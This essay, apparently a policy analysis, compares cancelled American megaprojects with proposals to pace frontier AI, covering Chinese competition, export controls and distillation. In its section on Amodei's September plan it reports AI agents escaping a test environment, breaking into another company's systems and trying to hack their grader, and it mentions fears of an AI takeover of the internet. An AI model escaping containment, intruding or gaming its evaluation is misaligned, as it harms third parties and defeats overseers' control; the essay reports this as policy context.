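Apollo differs from the others because its hardware had already worked. Saturn V rockets sent seven crews to land on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and six of them did. NASA had planned three more landings, but it cancelled one in January 1970 and two that September, with its budget shrinking and the race with the Soviet Union over. It had already stopped ordering Saturn Vs. The last one to fly launched the Skylab space station in May 1973.

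The Soviet Union did not take over Moon landings from the United States. Its Moon rocket, the N1, had 30 engines in its first stage, and engineers never tested the whole stage on the ground before flight. All four launches failed. The last two took place in 1971 and 1972, after NASA had cancelled its later landings, so the Soviet effort continued for a while after the race was mostly over. The government suspended the N1 program in 1974. Soviet engineers later built another very large rocket, Energia, which flew successfully in 1987 and 1988, but they never used it to send people to the Moon.

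Robots did part of the scientific work. The Soviet probe Luna 16 brought back about 100 grams of lunar soil in September 1970, the same month as NASA's second round of cancellations. Apollo brought back 382 kilograms in all. China has since returned nearly four kilograms with two robotic missions, including the first samples from the far side, where no Apollo crew landed.

In late 2026 both the United States and China are preparing to land people on the Moon. NASA sent a crew round the Moon in April on Artemis II. Artemis III will practise docking with landers built by SpaceX and Blue Origin in Earth orbit in 2027, and Artemis IV is to land in 2028 (Newsweek's *NASA Chief Warns China Is Closing Gap in ‘New Space Race’*). NASA is waiting for tests to show which company's lander is better before choosing one, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028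 moon landing*.

China intends to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030. One Long March-10 rocket will carry the lander and another will carry the crew's spacecraft, and the lander and spacecraft will dock in lunar orbit. Each rocket can send about 27 tonnes towards the Moon, so two can send slightly more than a single Saturn V, which could send about 48 tonnes. Xinhua's Russian service reports that China has tested the lander's take-off and landing, the spacecraft's escape system and the rocket at low altitude. As of late November, the complete rocket had not made its first test flight, according to Xinhua's *China steadily advances lunar exploration endeavors* (2026).

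Either date could slip. NASA was aiming for 2024 when it started the Artemis programme, and neither country has flown its lander yet. If China lands in 2030, it will be 60 years after NASA cancelled the last Apollo missions and 20 years after most of the engineers who worked on them would have retired. China, now the country closest to matching Apollo, was hardly a competitor in 1970, when it had only just launched its first satellite.

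### What separates the cases

The table treats September 1970 as the end of the planned Apollo landings. Unfinished lags run to December 2026.

| Test | ISABELLE, October 1983 | Clinch River, October 1983 | Mohole, 1966 | Apollo, September 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Passed, −2 years | Passed, −10 years | Passed by a Japanese ship, 39 years | Failed so far, 56 years |
| Specification | Passed by the LHC, 28 years | Passed on size, −3.5 years | Failed so far, 60 years | Failed so far, 56 years |
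| Purpose | Main goal passed, −0.7 years | Failed so far, 43 years | Failed so far abroad, 60 years | Partly passed by robots, from 1970 |
| Continuation | Passed by the LHC, 26 years | Passed in Russia, 32 years | Newer Chinese ship since 2024, mantle not reached | No foreign landing yet, China aims for 2030 |

The result of the first test depended most on whether a rival was already at work. CERN was running its collider and France and the Soviet Union were running fast reactors before the Americans stopped, just as Concorde and the Tu-144 were already flying in 1971. None of these machines depended on an American withdrawal. But a rival can also fail, as the Soviet Moon programme did.

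A more revealing difference is whether the United States was ahead. It was ahead in ocean drilling in 1966 and in lunar landings in 1970, and its designs for the SST and the Super Collider were more ambitious than anything under way abroad. After 33 to 60 years, no follower has matched the specifications of any of these four projects. The United States was behind on the breeder, and a foreign reactor was already larger than the one it planned. ISABELLE falls in between because CERN had already reached the project's main goal but not its planned luminosity.

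One explanation is that a leader often plans a more ambitious project than anyone else needs. CERN could find the W boson with far fewer collisions than ISABELLE would have produced, and geologists could learn a lot from shallow holes. A follower that can get most of the benefit for less money has little reason to copy the leader's specification.

Practical uses helped some projects last. A reactor can produce electricity to sell for decades, but a country can be first on the Moon only once. France also used its Phénix breeder reactor to make plutonium for nuclear weapons, according to Schneider. Neither use saved the French programme once ordinary reactors and uranium were cheap. Russia, India and China have continued with fast reactors mainly because their governments want secure fuel supplies, and they have accepted costs that private companies probably would not.

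Other goals have lasted because people value them for their own sake. Nobody needs to reach the mantle or walk on the Moon again to make money, but scientists and space agencies still pursue both goals half a century after the original projects ended. Finding a government willing to pay can take so long that a new country becomes capable of the work, as China has.

These explanations fit the six projects, counting the SST and the Super Collider, but six is too few to test them properly. The three yes-or-no features (a rival at work, a practical use and a goal valued for its own sake) can combine in eight ways.

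### Which cancelled projects get remembered

The six projects are also a biased sample. Governments tend to cancel weak projects, and other countries may fail to match them because they are not worth matching. Clinch River is the clearest example. Several countries built similar or larger reactors, and their experience suggests that the American one would not have paid for itself either.

A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a government starts 100 big projects, half sound and half weak, and foreigners eventually match 80 per cent of the sound ones and 20 per cent of the weak ones. They match 50 of the 100. If the government cancels 5 sound projects and 20 weak ones, foreigners match 4 of each, or 8 out of 25, which is 32 per cent. Somebody who studied just the cancelled projects would conclude that foreigners usually fail, even though they match four out of five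 sound projects.

Selective memory can instead raise the figure, because a cancelled project is easier to remember if a famous foreign machine did something similar. If people remember 6 of the 8 projects that foreigners matched but only 4 of the 17 that they did not, the success rate among remembered projects is 60 per cent, while the rate among all cancelled projects is still 32 per cent. In the actual record, this bias probably affects the existence test most, because Concorde and the LHC are famous even though they did not match the American designs.

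Few people would list the molten-salt reactor with the SST, but less famous cases can be just as informative. Cochran and colleagues describe an experimental reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that ran from 1965 to 1969 on fuel dissolved in molten salt. The US government, already committed to sodium-cooled breeders, ended the molten-salt work in 1976. China started a small reactor of the same general type 47 years later, in 2023, with about a quarter of the American reactor's power.

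Apollo suffers least from the first bias, because NASA cancelled the remaining landings after earlier ones had succeeded. Those landings had shown that the Saturn V worked and that people could reach the Moon's surface, and the Soviet Union had already spent years trying to land there too. Even so, no other country has landed a person on the Moon in the 56 years since. A proven design and the lack of American competition were not enough without a government that still wanted to pay for a landing.

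## What is proposed for AI, and who is expected to carry on?

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that companies keep training AI models but take longer over it, which he calls pacing. This would not cancel any project. That November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that companies could not build AI safely.

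Others want to go further than Amodei's plan. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a report that urged the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of very powerful AI over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

### The September plan

Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of that time. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had begun to speed up its own development through recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build the next. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable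 swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought even an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each leading company gives outside experts much the same access as its own employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
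2. *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei prefers that democracies coordinate through checkpoints based on what a model can do. For example, a model that could break out of common test environments would need certified alignment before release. Amodei thinks companies could get round a limit on training compute more easily. He considers a ban on using AI for biological weapons feasible even with China, a speed limit on self-improvement barely possible, and a full pause unlikely any time soon.

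The plan also depends on keeping China behind. Amodei believes democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, so he wants the United States to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop Chinese laboratories from copying American models.

### The November speed limit

According to Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement*, the biggest question in the debate is now whether to restrict the use of AI to design better AI. Amodei's November essay outlines a law that would restrict this and announces steps that Anthropic is taking alone. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

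| | What Anthropic is doing | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a new model helps to improve later ones | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first, and longer if an agency decides |
| Outside evaluators | Has worked with METR, a safety nonprofit, since October | The same at every frontier company |
| Training | Has delayed its next model from November to January at least | No training past set capability levels without matching safety |
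| Release | Has paused general release of new frontier models | Outside testers could block a release |

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days to commercial pressure. The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control. Six waits of 14 days would postpone that by 84 days, and he thinks Anthropic should stop instead.

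The wait probably costs even less time than that. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If the company's researchers did without AI altogether for 14 days, they would still get through half as much work as usual, so they would lose

14 − (14 ÷ 2) = 7 days.

The real loss is smaller, because companies can go on using the previous model. On the same assumption, the 60 to 90 days in the proposed law would set research back by at most 30 to 45 days per model. The delay grows as AI does more of the research. If AI made the work ten times as fast, a 14-day wait would set it back by up to 12.6 days. The rule is therefore mild now and would slow companies more if self-improvement accelerated, which is when Amodei most wants them to slow down.

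### Supporters, critics and the White House

Besides Altman and Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the September essay within hours. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

The Trump administration "flatly rejected" the industry's calls to slow down, according to *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). In Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), Johnson warns about losing the edge to China, but he also says that companies should slow down if they want to and that AI needs independent auditors. Amodei also opposes a moratorium, but he and Johnson disagree about whether the government should make companies slow down.

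On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*), but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

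Amodei welcomed the Accord because it recommends steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposed. But controls and audits affect how carefully a company works, and only indirectly how fast. The White House and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei also welcomed. The part of his plan that would slow American companies down, a common limit on their pace, has no government backing so far.

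### Who would take the lead?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has expressed the fear of China most strongly. In June he said America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, a few days before Amodei's essay, he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*). He has since softened a little, telling Curi and Caputo that the United States was open to talks with China on avoiding shared risks. By October he was criticising AI "alarmism" but accepted that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable (International Business Times, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*).

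Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be very dangerous. But he thinks the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He supports three bills to tighten export controls.

But if one American company slowed down alone, another American company would probably overtake it before any Chinese one did. Amodei says the American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Any company that followed Johnson's suggestion to slow down by choice would therefore risk losing customers to the others. This is why Amodei wants rules that cover every American laboratory.

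### How far behind is China?

Estimates of how far American AI models lead Chinese ones range from a few months to a year. According to Parekh, Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Qi (2026) cites a narrower gap in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The article quotes Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which puts the difference in overall performance between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. It also quotes the bank JPMorgan, which found that two Chinese models from the summer, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, had come close to the American frontier and were much cheaper to run.

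Converting a gap of 2.7 per cent into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. If the best score rises by one per cent a month, the gap is less than three months, but at 0.3 per cent a month it is nine. Comparisons of released models may also understate the American lead while Anthropic is holding back new models.

If the American lead is 6 to 12 months, a six-week delay like Anthropic's would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it if every American laboratory did the same. The proposed waiting period could use up more, because it could delay each model by up to 45 days, which adds up to six months over four models. This assumes that Chinese laboratories would keep up the American pace and not wait themselves.

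The gap in compute is much wider. Avi Parrack of Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reports that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres, but definitions of a data centre differ, and counting them does not measure their computing power.

### What nine times the compute could buy

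Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that this compute is America's real advantage. He puts the US lead at only a few months in research but several years in compute. By pacing he means running AI research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that laboratories use for it, while continuing to use AI. He assumes that pacing would make AI safer and asks only whether the country can afford it.

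One leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. This is less than nine, presumably because more companies share the American total. The American laboratory can use the extra compute to run more experiments at once and to put more AI researchers to work. But its research does not go 3.5 times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack's rough estimate is 1.9 times, which is close to what a square-root rule would give:

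√3.5 ≈ 1.87.

Under such a rule, a laboratory needs four times the compute to work twice as fast. An American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart could therefore match the Chinese laboratory's speed with 29 per cent of its own compute and use the rest for safety and security. If it used 57 per cent, twice the Chinese laboratory's total, it would work about 1.4 times as fast and its lead would still grow. If it let its lead disappear, it could win it back. With all its compute, it would work at 1.9 times the Chinese speed and gain 0.9 months every month, so it would rebuild a six-month lead in just under seven months.

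Recent history fits this argument poorly. If American laboratories had been doing research nearly twice as fast, their lead should have grown, but it shrank, according to the Stanford figures. One likely reason is that a follower can avoid some of the research by training its model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation, or by stealing the model. Parrack accepts that the American lead is partly an illusion while this is possible, and he wants laboratories to use the time gained from pacing to improve their security. Another possible reason is that AI has only recently begun to do much of the research, so extra compute used to matter less.

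Parrack also thinks a slowdown might cause no delay at all. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and more careful work might have avoided some of these. The argument is plausible, but it relies on the experience of one company.

His other argument concerns the use of AI rather than its development. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States nine, and China spends half of its unit on research. If an American laboratory matched that, the compute left over for everything else would favour the United States by

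(9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 17 to 1.

If four American laboratories each matched it, the ratio would still be 14 to 1. The United States could therefore run far more AI in its economy and armed forces even if Chinese models were just as good.

Parrack considers three objections:

- *China might pool its compute when American companies could not.* If China had four equal laboratories and merged them, the result would have more compute than one American laboratory, by 4 units to 3.5. American companies would find it hard to respond in kind, since Amodei already wants a waiver from competition law for much looser cooperation.
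- *Export controls might fail during the slowdown.* If the national ratio fell from nine to three and the gap between laboratories shrank in proportion, an American laboratory would have only about 1.2 times its counterpart's compute. By the square-root rule, its research would be just 8 per cent faster.
- *The United States might lose its lead by accident.* If officials believed the lead was 12 months and allowed a slowdown of nine, but the lead was really six, China would end up three months ahead.

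A failure of export controls looks the most serious of these, because all of Parrack's arguments about compute depend on the ratio. Pacing looks acceptable as long as the controls hold and laboratories can protect their models from theft.

### Doubts about the race

The Chinese experts Qi interviewed see little difference between Amodei and the officials who rejected his plan. They think both want to contain China and preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said American companies were nervous about how fast Chinese models were improving and wanted everyone else to slow down. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge.

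The experts are right that the plan would hold China back, since Amodei openly combines the slowdown with tighter export controls. But that does not show his safety worries are insincere. Ma also predicted that no company would really slow down. Anthropic has since delayed its next model, though only by weeks. The Chinese Foreign Ministry called on countries to develop AI together and warned against "fear-mongering". Neither the ministry nor the experts said whether Chinese laboratories would slow down if American ones did.

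Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he doubts Amodei's claim that China could dominate democracies militarily if it took the lead. Bauschard asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A country also needs factories, energy, minerals and trained people to turn a model into drones, so a better test score alone is not a military advantage. A lead would matter if it lasted longer than the gap between two model releases and let one country do something the other could not counter, such as disabling its rival's weapons through cyberattacks.

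Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese government. This criticism is only partly fair, because the passage Bauschard quotes says that Chinese projects would run the same risk of losing control. Bauschard is more convincing when he warns that a very large American lead could also be dangerous. If China's leaders thought the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage, they might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work.

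### Precedents from banking and arms control

Amodei takes his precedents from other fields. He compares embedded evaluators with the officials regulators place inside banks, and a limit on self-improvement with the SALT agreements, which limited US and Soviet nuclear missiles. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the comparison with banks because banks admit supervisors only when the law makes them. He thinks evaluators who depend on the company's goodwill would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal.

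These comparisons help to judge whether companies and governments would keep to a slowdown. The supersonic airliner and the Super Collider instead help to judge what followers do once the leader slows down.

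## Where does the comparison with AI hold, and where does it fail?

The two cases are more useful the more closely AI resembles an airliner or a collider. The table compares AI with both on eight features. The last column shows how each feature changes the chance that another country takes over the frontier after an American slowdown, relative to the SST and the SSC.

| Feature | SST and SSC | AI | Foreign takeover |
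|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Governments, year by year | Mostly investors and customers | Likelier |
| Revenue and demand | No assured buyer | Large, for followers too | Likelier |
| Military value | Little | Considerable | Likelier |
| Followers | One or two, with lesser designs | Dozens of companies, the best a few months behind | Likelier |
| Copying | Slow, even with blueprints | Quick | Catching up likelier, overtaking less clear |
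| Time to build one generation | More than a decade | Weeks to months | Sooner, if it happens |
| Scarce inputs | Followers made them or did without | Advanced chips, which Washington restricts | Less likely |
| What the leader does | Stops | Slows down | Less likely |

More rows point towards a takeover than away from it, but the count is misleading because a shortage of chips could outweigh most of the other rows.

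### Money, buyers and soldiers

Congress could end each American machine with one vote because nobody else was willing to pay for it. AI companies raise their money from private investors. Anthropic was worth more than $1.27 trillion at the end of its first day on the Nasdaq in November 2026, according to the Chinese business site TMTPost. Chinese developers have much less money, but they don't depend on an annual vote either. Their political risk is a government crackdown. Dan Wang of Stanford's Hoover Institution writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the heads of Chinese laboratories can never forget how Beijing cracked down on Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, in 2020.

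Chinese AI also has the customers that Concorde lacked. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, which alarmed investors in January 2025, but that by August 2026 the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. So a Chinese developer can earn money without having the world's best model, whereas Concorde lost money even though it was the fastest airliner in service.

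That keeps followers in business but doesn't necessarily push them to the frontier. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers also compete on other measures, partly because they are short of resources and partly because Beijing has other priorities. One priority is cheap AI for factories. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, found that the government was encouraging companies to build small models that cost little to run. CERN made a similar choice when it settled for a cheaper collider that could still do most of the research.

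Military value could override such thrift, because a government that believes its security is at stake will pay for a machine that no customer would buy. Neither the SST nor the Super Collider could test this. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Biological weapons are an even closer precedent, because the United States gave up its programme, which President Nixon ended in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then breached it by secretly expanding its own programme. The follower carried on after the leader stopped, even without a market. This case is therefore better evidence than Concorde of what China would do with a military technology.

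### More followers, and easier copying

Boeing's design had only two rivals, Concorde and the Tu-144, and the Super Collider had only one, CERN. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) points out that China has dozens of capable AI developers. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, counted at least 28 flagship models from ten of them from the start of the year to 22 September.

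Having more followers makes it more likely that one will pass the leader, if they can fail for different reasons. Suppose each has a one in ten chance of passing the leader, independently of the others. With two followers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent. With ten, it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. But Chinese companies all face the same chip controls, and if chips are what holds them back, the chance that at least one succeeds may be little higher with ten companies than with two.

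Copying is also much easier than it was. Soviet engineers reportedly had Concorde's blueprints but still lacked suitable engines. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run it. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model once its weights are public. The leading American laboratories keep their best models' weights secret, but Parrack warns that these laboratories are not on course to protect the weights from a determined government and would probably need help to do so.

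Distillation requires only the better model's answers, not the file. AsiaOne describes a project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages and used these to train one of Alibaba's models further. The method passes on selected skills, not everything the better model can do. An American official told Reuters that distillation on an industrial scale was the main reason Chinese developers had narrowed the gap. Two people who knew the developers' work disagreed and gave as much credit to engineering, algorithms and data.

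If the official is right, the Chinese would find it harder to take the lead than to stay close behind. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow down alone, argues that developers who learn from American models would slow down too if those models stopped improving. The essay calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American ones. Amodei accepts part of the argument, writing that being ahead also accelerates the field.

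There is now some evidence that Chinese AI developers depend on American companies' models. Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5 partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to one person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Concorde's builders did not depend on Boeing in this way.

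### Sixteen years and a few months

The LHC produced its first high-energy collisions 16.4 years after the House stopped the Super Collider, and 15.3 years after CERN's Council approved it. Measured in the time needed to build a collider, the lag was therefore

16.4 ÷ 15.3 ≈ 1.1.

An equivalent lag in AI would be about 1.1 times the interval between model generations, so its length depends heavily on which interval one uses. 新智元 counted 14 flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 265 days, an average of one every 19 days. Anthropic alone released Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, usually takes six months between major releases and expects to take a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad.

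| Interval | Length | 1.1 intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Between flagships from either Anthropic or OpenAI | 19 days | 3 weeks |
| From Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | 60 days | 2 months |
| Between Moonshot's major releases | 6 months | 6 to 7 months |
| The same without computing power abroad | 12 months or more | 13 months or more |

The time Moonshot takes to produce a major release is the fairest match for CERN's 15.3 years, because both measure how long the follower took to build. CERN took about thirty times as long to build a collider, so the sixteen-year lag in physics is not by itself a reason to expect one that long in AI.

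The converted figures are not forecasts either, partly because generations differ in size. The LHC has multiplied the energy record by seven, while many AI releases are small improvements. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into an index of model ability, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the score rises by little more than 2 points in 60 days, and it would take nearly four such intervals to match the gap of about 8 points between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

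The intervals also leave out the slowest part of the work, which is building the infrastructure. CERN could build the LHC in 15 years because it already had a tunnel, and Moonshot can produce a model in six months because the chips and data centres already exist. Wang thinks Chinese chips will need at least another decade to come close to competing with the best American ones. If a Chinese developer had to wait for those chips, its lag would be much closer to CERN's.

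The usual estimate that China is "a few months" behind the frontier has different problems. Epoch AI found that the best models with published weights, the strongest of which are Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, in 2026. Four months equals 8 points only if the frontier has lately been rising at about 24 points a year. A follower advancing at the older rate of 14 points a year would need nearly seven months to gain 8 points.

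Those months would also take the follower only to where the Americans are now. They don't show how long it would need to go further, particularly without better models to learn from. CERN has now had 33 years, more than twice the time it took to build the LHC, and has not reached the energy planned for the Super Collider.

### Do industries move abroad when one country stops them?

Jeffrey Heninger, who studied the history of technology for the research group AI Impacts, thinks foreign efforts usually don't carry the frontier forward. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), he argues that most innovation in an industry comes from one or a few cities. Such a cluster is hard to build because it needs educated people, capital, reliable laws and a prospect of profit in the same place. If regulation destroys a cluster, the people and money tend to go into other work instead of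 forming a new one abroad. Copying an existing technology is much easier, so he thinks governments can prevent invention more easily than they can stop existing technology from spreading.

Heninger's main example is nuclear power. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission projected that reactors would supply 55.8 per cent of American electricity by 2000, but their share has been about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. After 1978, American companies did not start another reactor that they would finish until 2013, when they began Vogtle 3 in Georgia. Heninger blames increasingly strict regulation. He adds that other countries still use reactor types from before 1970, although the rules applied only in the United States. Even China's novel reactors are based on old designs. Its pebble-bed reactor, which began producing power in 2021, derives from a German one that ran from 1967 to 1988, and its small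 molten-salt reactor derives from the American experiment at Oak Ridge.

The example supports Heninger on invention but not on construction. By Wang's count, China has 39 nuclear power plants under construction and the United States has none, so the frontier did move if it is measured by how many reactors a country can build. Heninger may also blame American regulation too much for the lack of new designs. Breeder reactors failed commercially in France and Japan, under those governments' own rules, because uranium was cheap and ordinary reactors worked.

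The Super Collider fits his argument only partly. The laboratory in Texas broke up and its 2,000 employees scattered, as he would expect. But CERN already existed, so hundreds of American university physicists joined it.

The main difficulty in applying the argument to AI is that China would not have to attract a cluster from California, since it has its own in Beijing and Hangzhou. Heninger himself lists three ways in which AI may differ from his examples: researchers can do much of the work remotely, anyone can send a finished system across a border as software, and simple economic models suggest that powerful AI would greatly enrich whoever adopts it.

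One of Heninger's readers argued that politicians will be more reluctant to restrict AI than nuclear power because a company can train and sell a model within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later, while a reactor takes far longer. Heninger answered that policymakers expected AI to add perhaps one percentage point to economic growth, which was no more than other technologies that governments had rejected. His answer was reasonable in 2023 but is a poor one now that the US government treats AI as a race it has to win.

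Another reader complained that he had left out the bans that failed, many of them on things people can make secretly and with few resources. The objection matters more for copies of existing models, which a small group can download and hide, than for the frontier, where development takes data centres that use as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide.

### The reply from chips

Heninger's best reply to these objections is that several stages of the supply chain for advanced chips depend on one or a few companies, and the machines they use are expensive and easy to track. Training a leading model takes many chips in places that governments can find, even though researchers can write code anywhere. American law can also be enforced against people who operate abroad. Heninger points out that the United States prosecuted Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, although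 he had moved his business to the Bahamas.

Scott Alexander makes a related argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He divides the race into compute, models and applications, and finds the United States furthest ahead in compute, by a growing ratio of roughly ten to one. (Wang puts the ratio at seven and Parrack at nine.) Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses China's own chips, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

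Neither earlier case had an input like this. Concorde's designers avoided titanium by flying more slowly, and CERN developed stronger superconducting magnets than the Americans had planned to use. A follower in AI can reduce the compute it needs by writing better software, but it can't do without chips. Wang says many Chinese researchers move to the United States partly because they get more compute there. A slowdown that left American data centres running would not remove that incentive.

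Asia Society's article questions whether denying China chips can preserve a lead. It says the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to about two or three, despite the controls. That figure is at the low end of current estimates, but it is hard to dispute that the gap has narrowed. However, the controls had large loopholes in those years. Chinese companies rented American chips in other countries and distilled American models, and both have only recently become harder. Electricity may give China an advantage later. China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, ten times as much as the United States, but AI developers can make little use of that power without chips.

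For now, the chip shortage seems the best reason to doubt that China would move far ahead if American AI progress slowed, though it is a weaker reason to doubt that China would catch up.

### Controlling the market

The American ban on supersonic flight over land and the fight over landing rights in New York hindered Concorde, but they did not stop Britain and France from building it. American airlines dropped the aircraft mainly because of its cost.

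Restricting Chinese companies' access to American customers would work in much the same way, and probably less well. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the US government had imposed no general ban on Chinese models with published weights. It was relying on narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases, while American companies added technical defences against distillation. A wider ban would cost Chinese developers some revenue, but they would keep their home market and most of the rest of the world. It would also be hard to enforce, because American companies can download Chinese models and run them on their own computers, whereas an airport can turn an aircraft away. By Cloutier and colleagues' figures, Fireworks, an American firm that runs open models for customers, was handling twice as much text a day this summer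 as OpenAI's service for developers did in late March.

Chip controls restrict foreign developers' ability to build AI models rather than to sell them. The nearest equivalent for Concorde would have been an American refusal to supply an engine that Europe could not make, but Concorde's engine was British. On 15 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule, effective four days later, against using data centres in third countries to get round the existing controls (BIS, 2026). People who spoke to Reuters expected the rule to delay Z.AI's next flagship model until at least the first quarter of 2027, and to double the time between Moonshot's releases if it lost all its foreign computing power.

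These expectations come from anonymous sources a week after the rule took effect, so they may prove too pessimistic. Z.AI has already released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. But doubling the follower's building time would be a far larger effect than American policy had on Concorde's schedule.

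### Cancelling and pacing

Nobody revived either cancelled machine. When NASA returned to large supersonic airliners in 1990, it and the manufacturers started from a new design. In Texas, the government closed a laboratory whose staff had taken years to recruit. A cancelled programme soon loses its staff, suppliers and equipment, so restarting it costs nearly as much as building it up the first time.

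A paced programme keeps all of these. An AI company that takes longer over its next model still has its researchers and data centres, and can sell its current model in the meantime. The Super Collider, by contrast, could produce no physics until it was finished, so slowing the work made the project easier to cancel. President Clinton's 1993 plan to stretch out construction raised the total cost, and Congress cancelled the project that October.

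Pacing also leaves a follower with more to do. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and measure each side's speed against the leader's old one, so that 1 is full speed. The lead then lasts

6 months ÷ (follower's speed − leader's speed).

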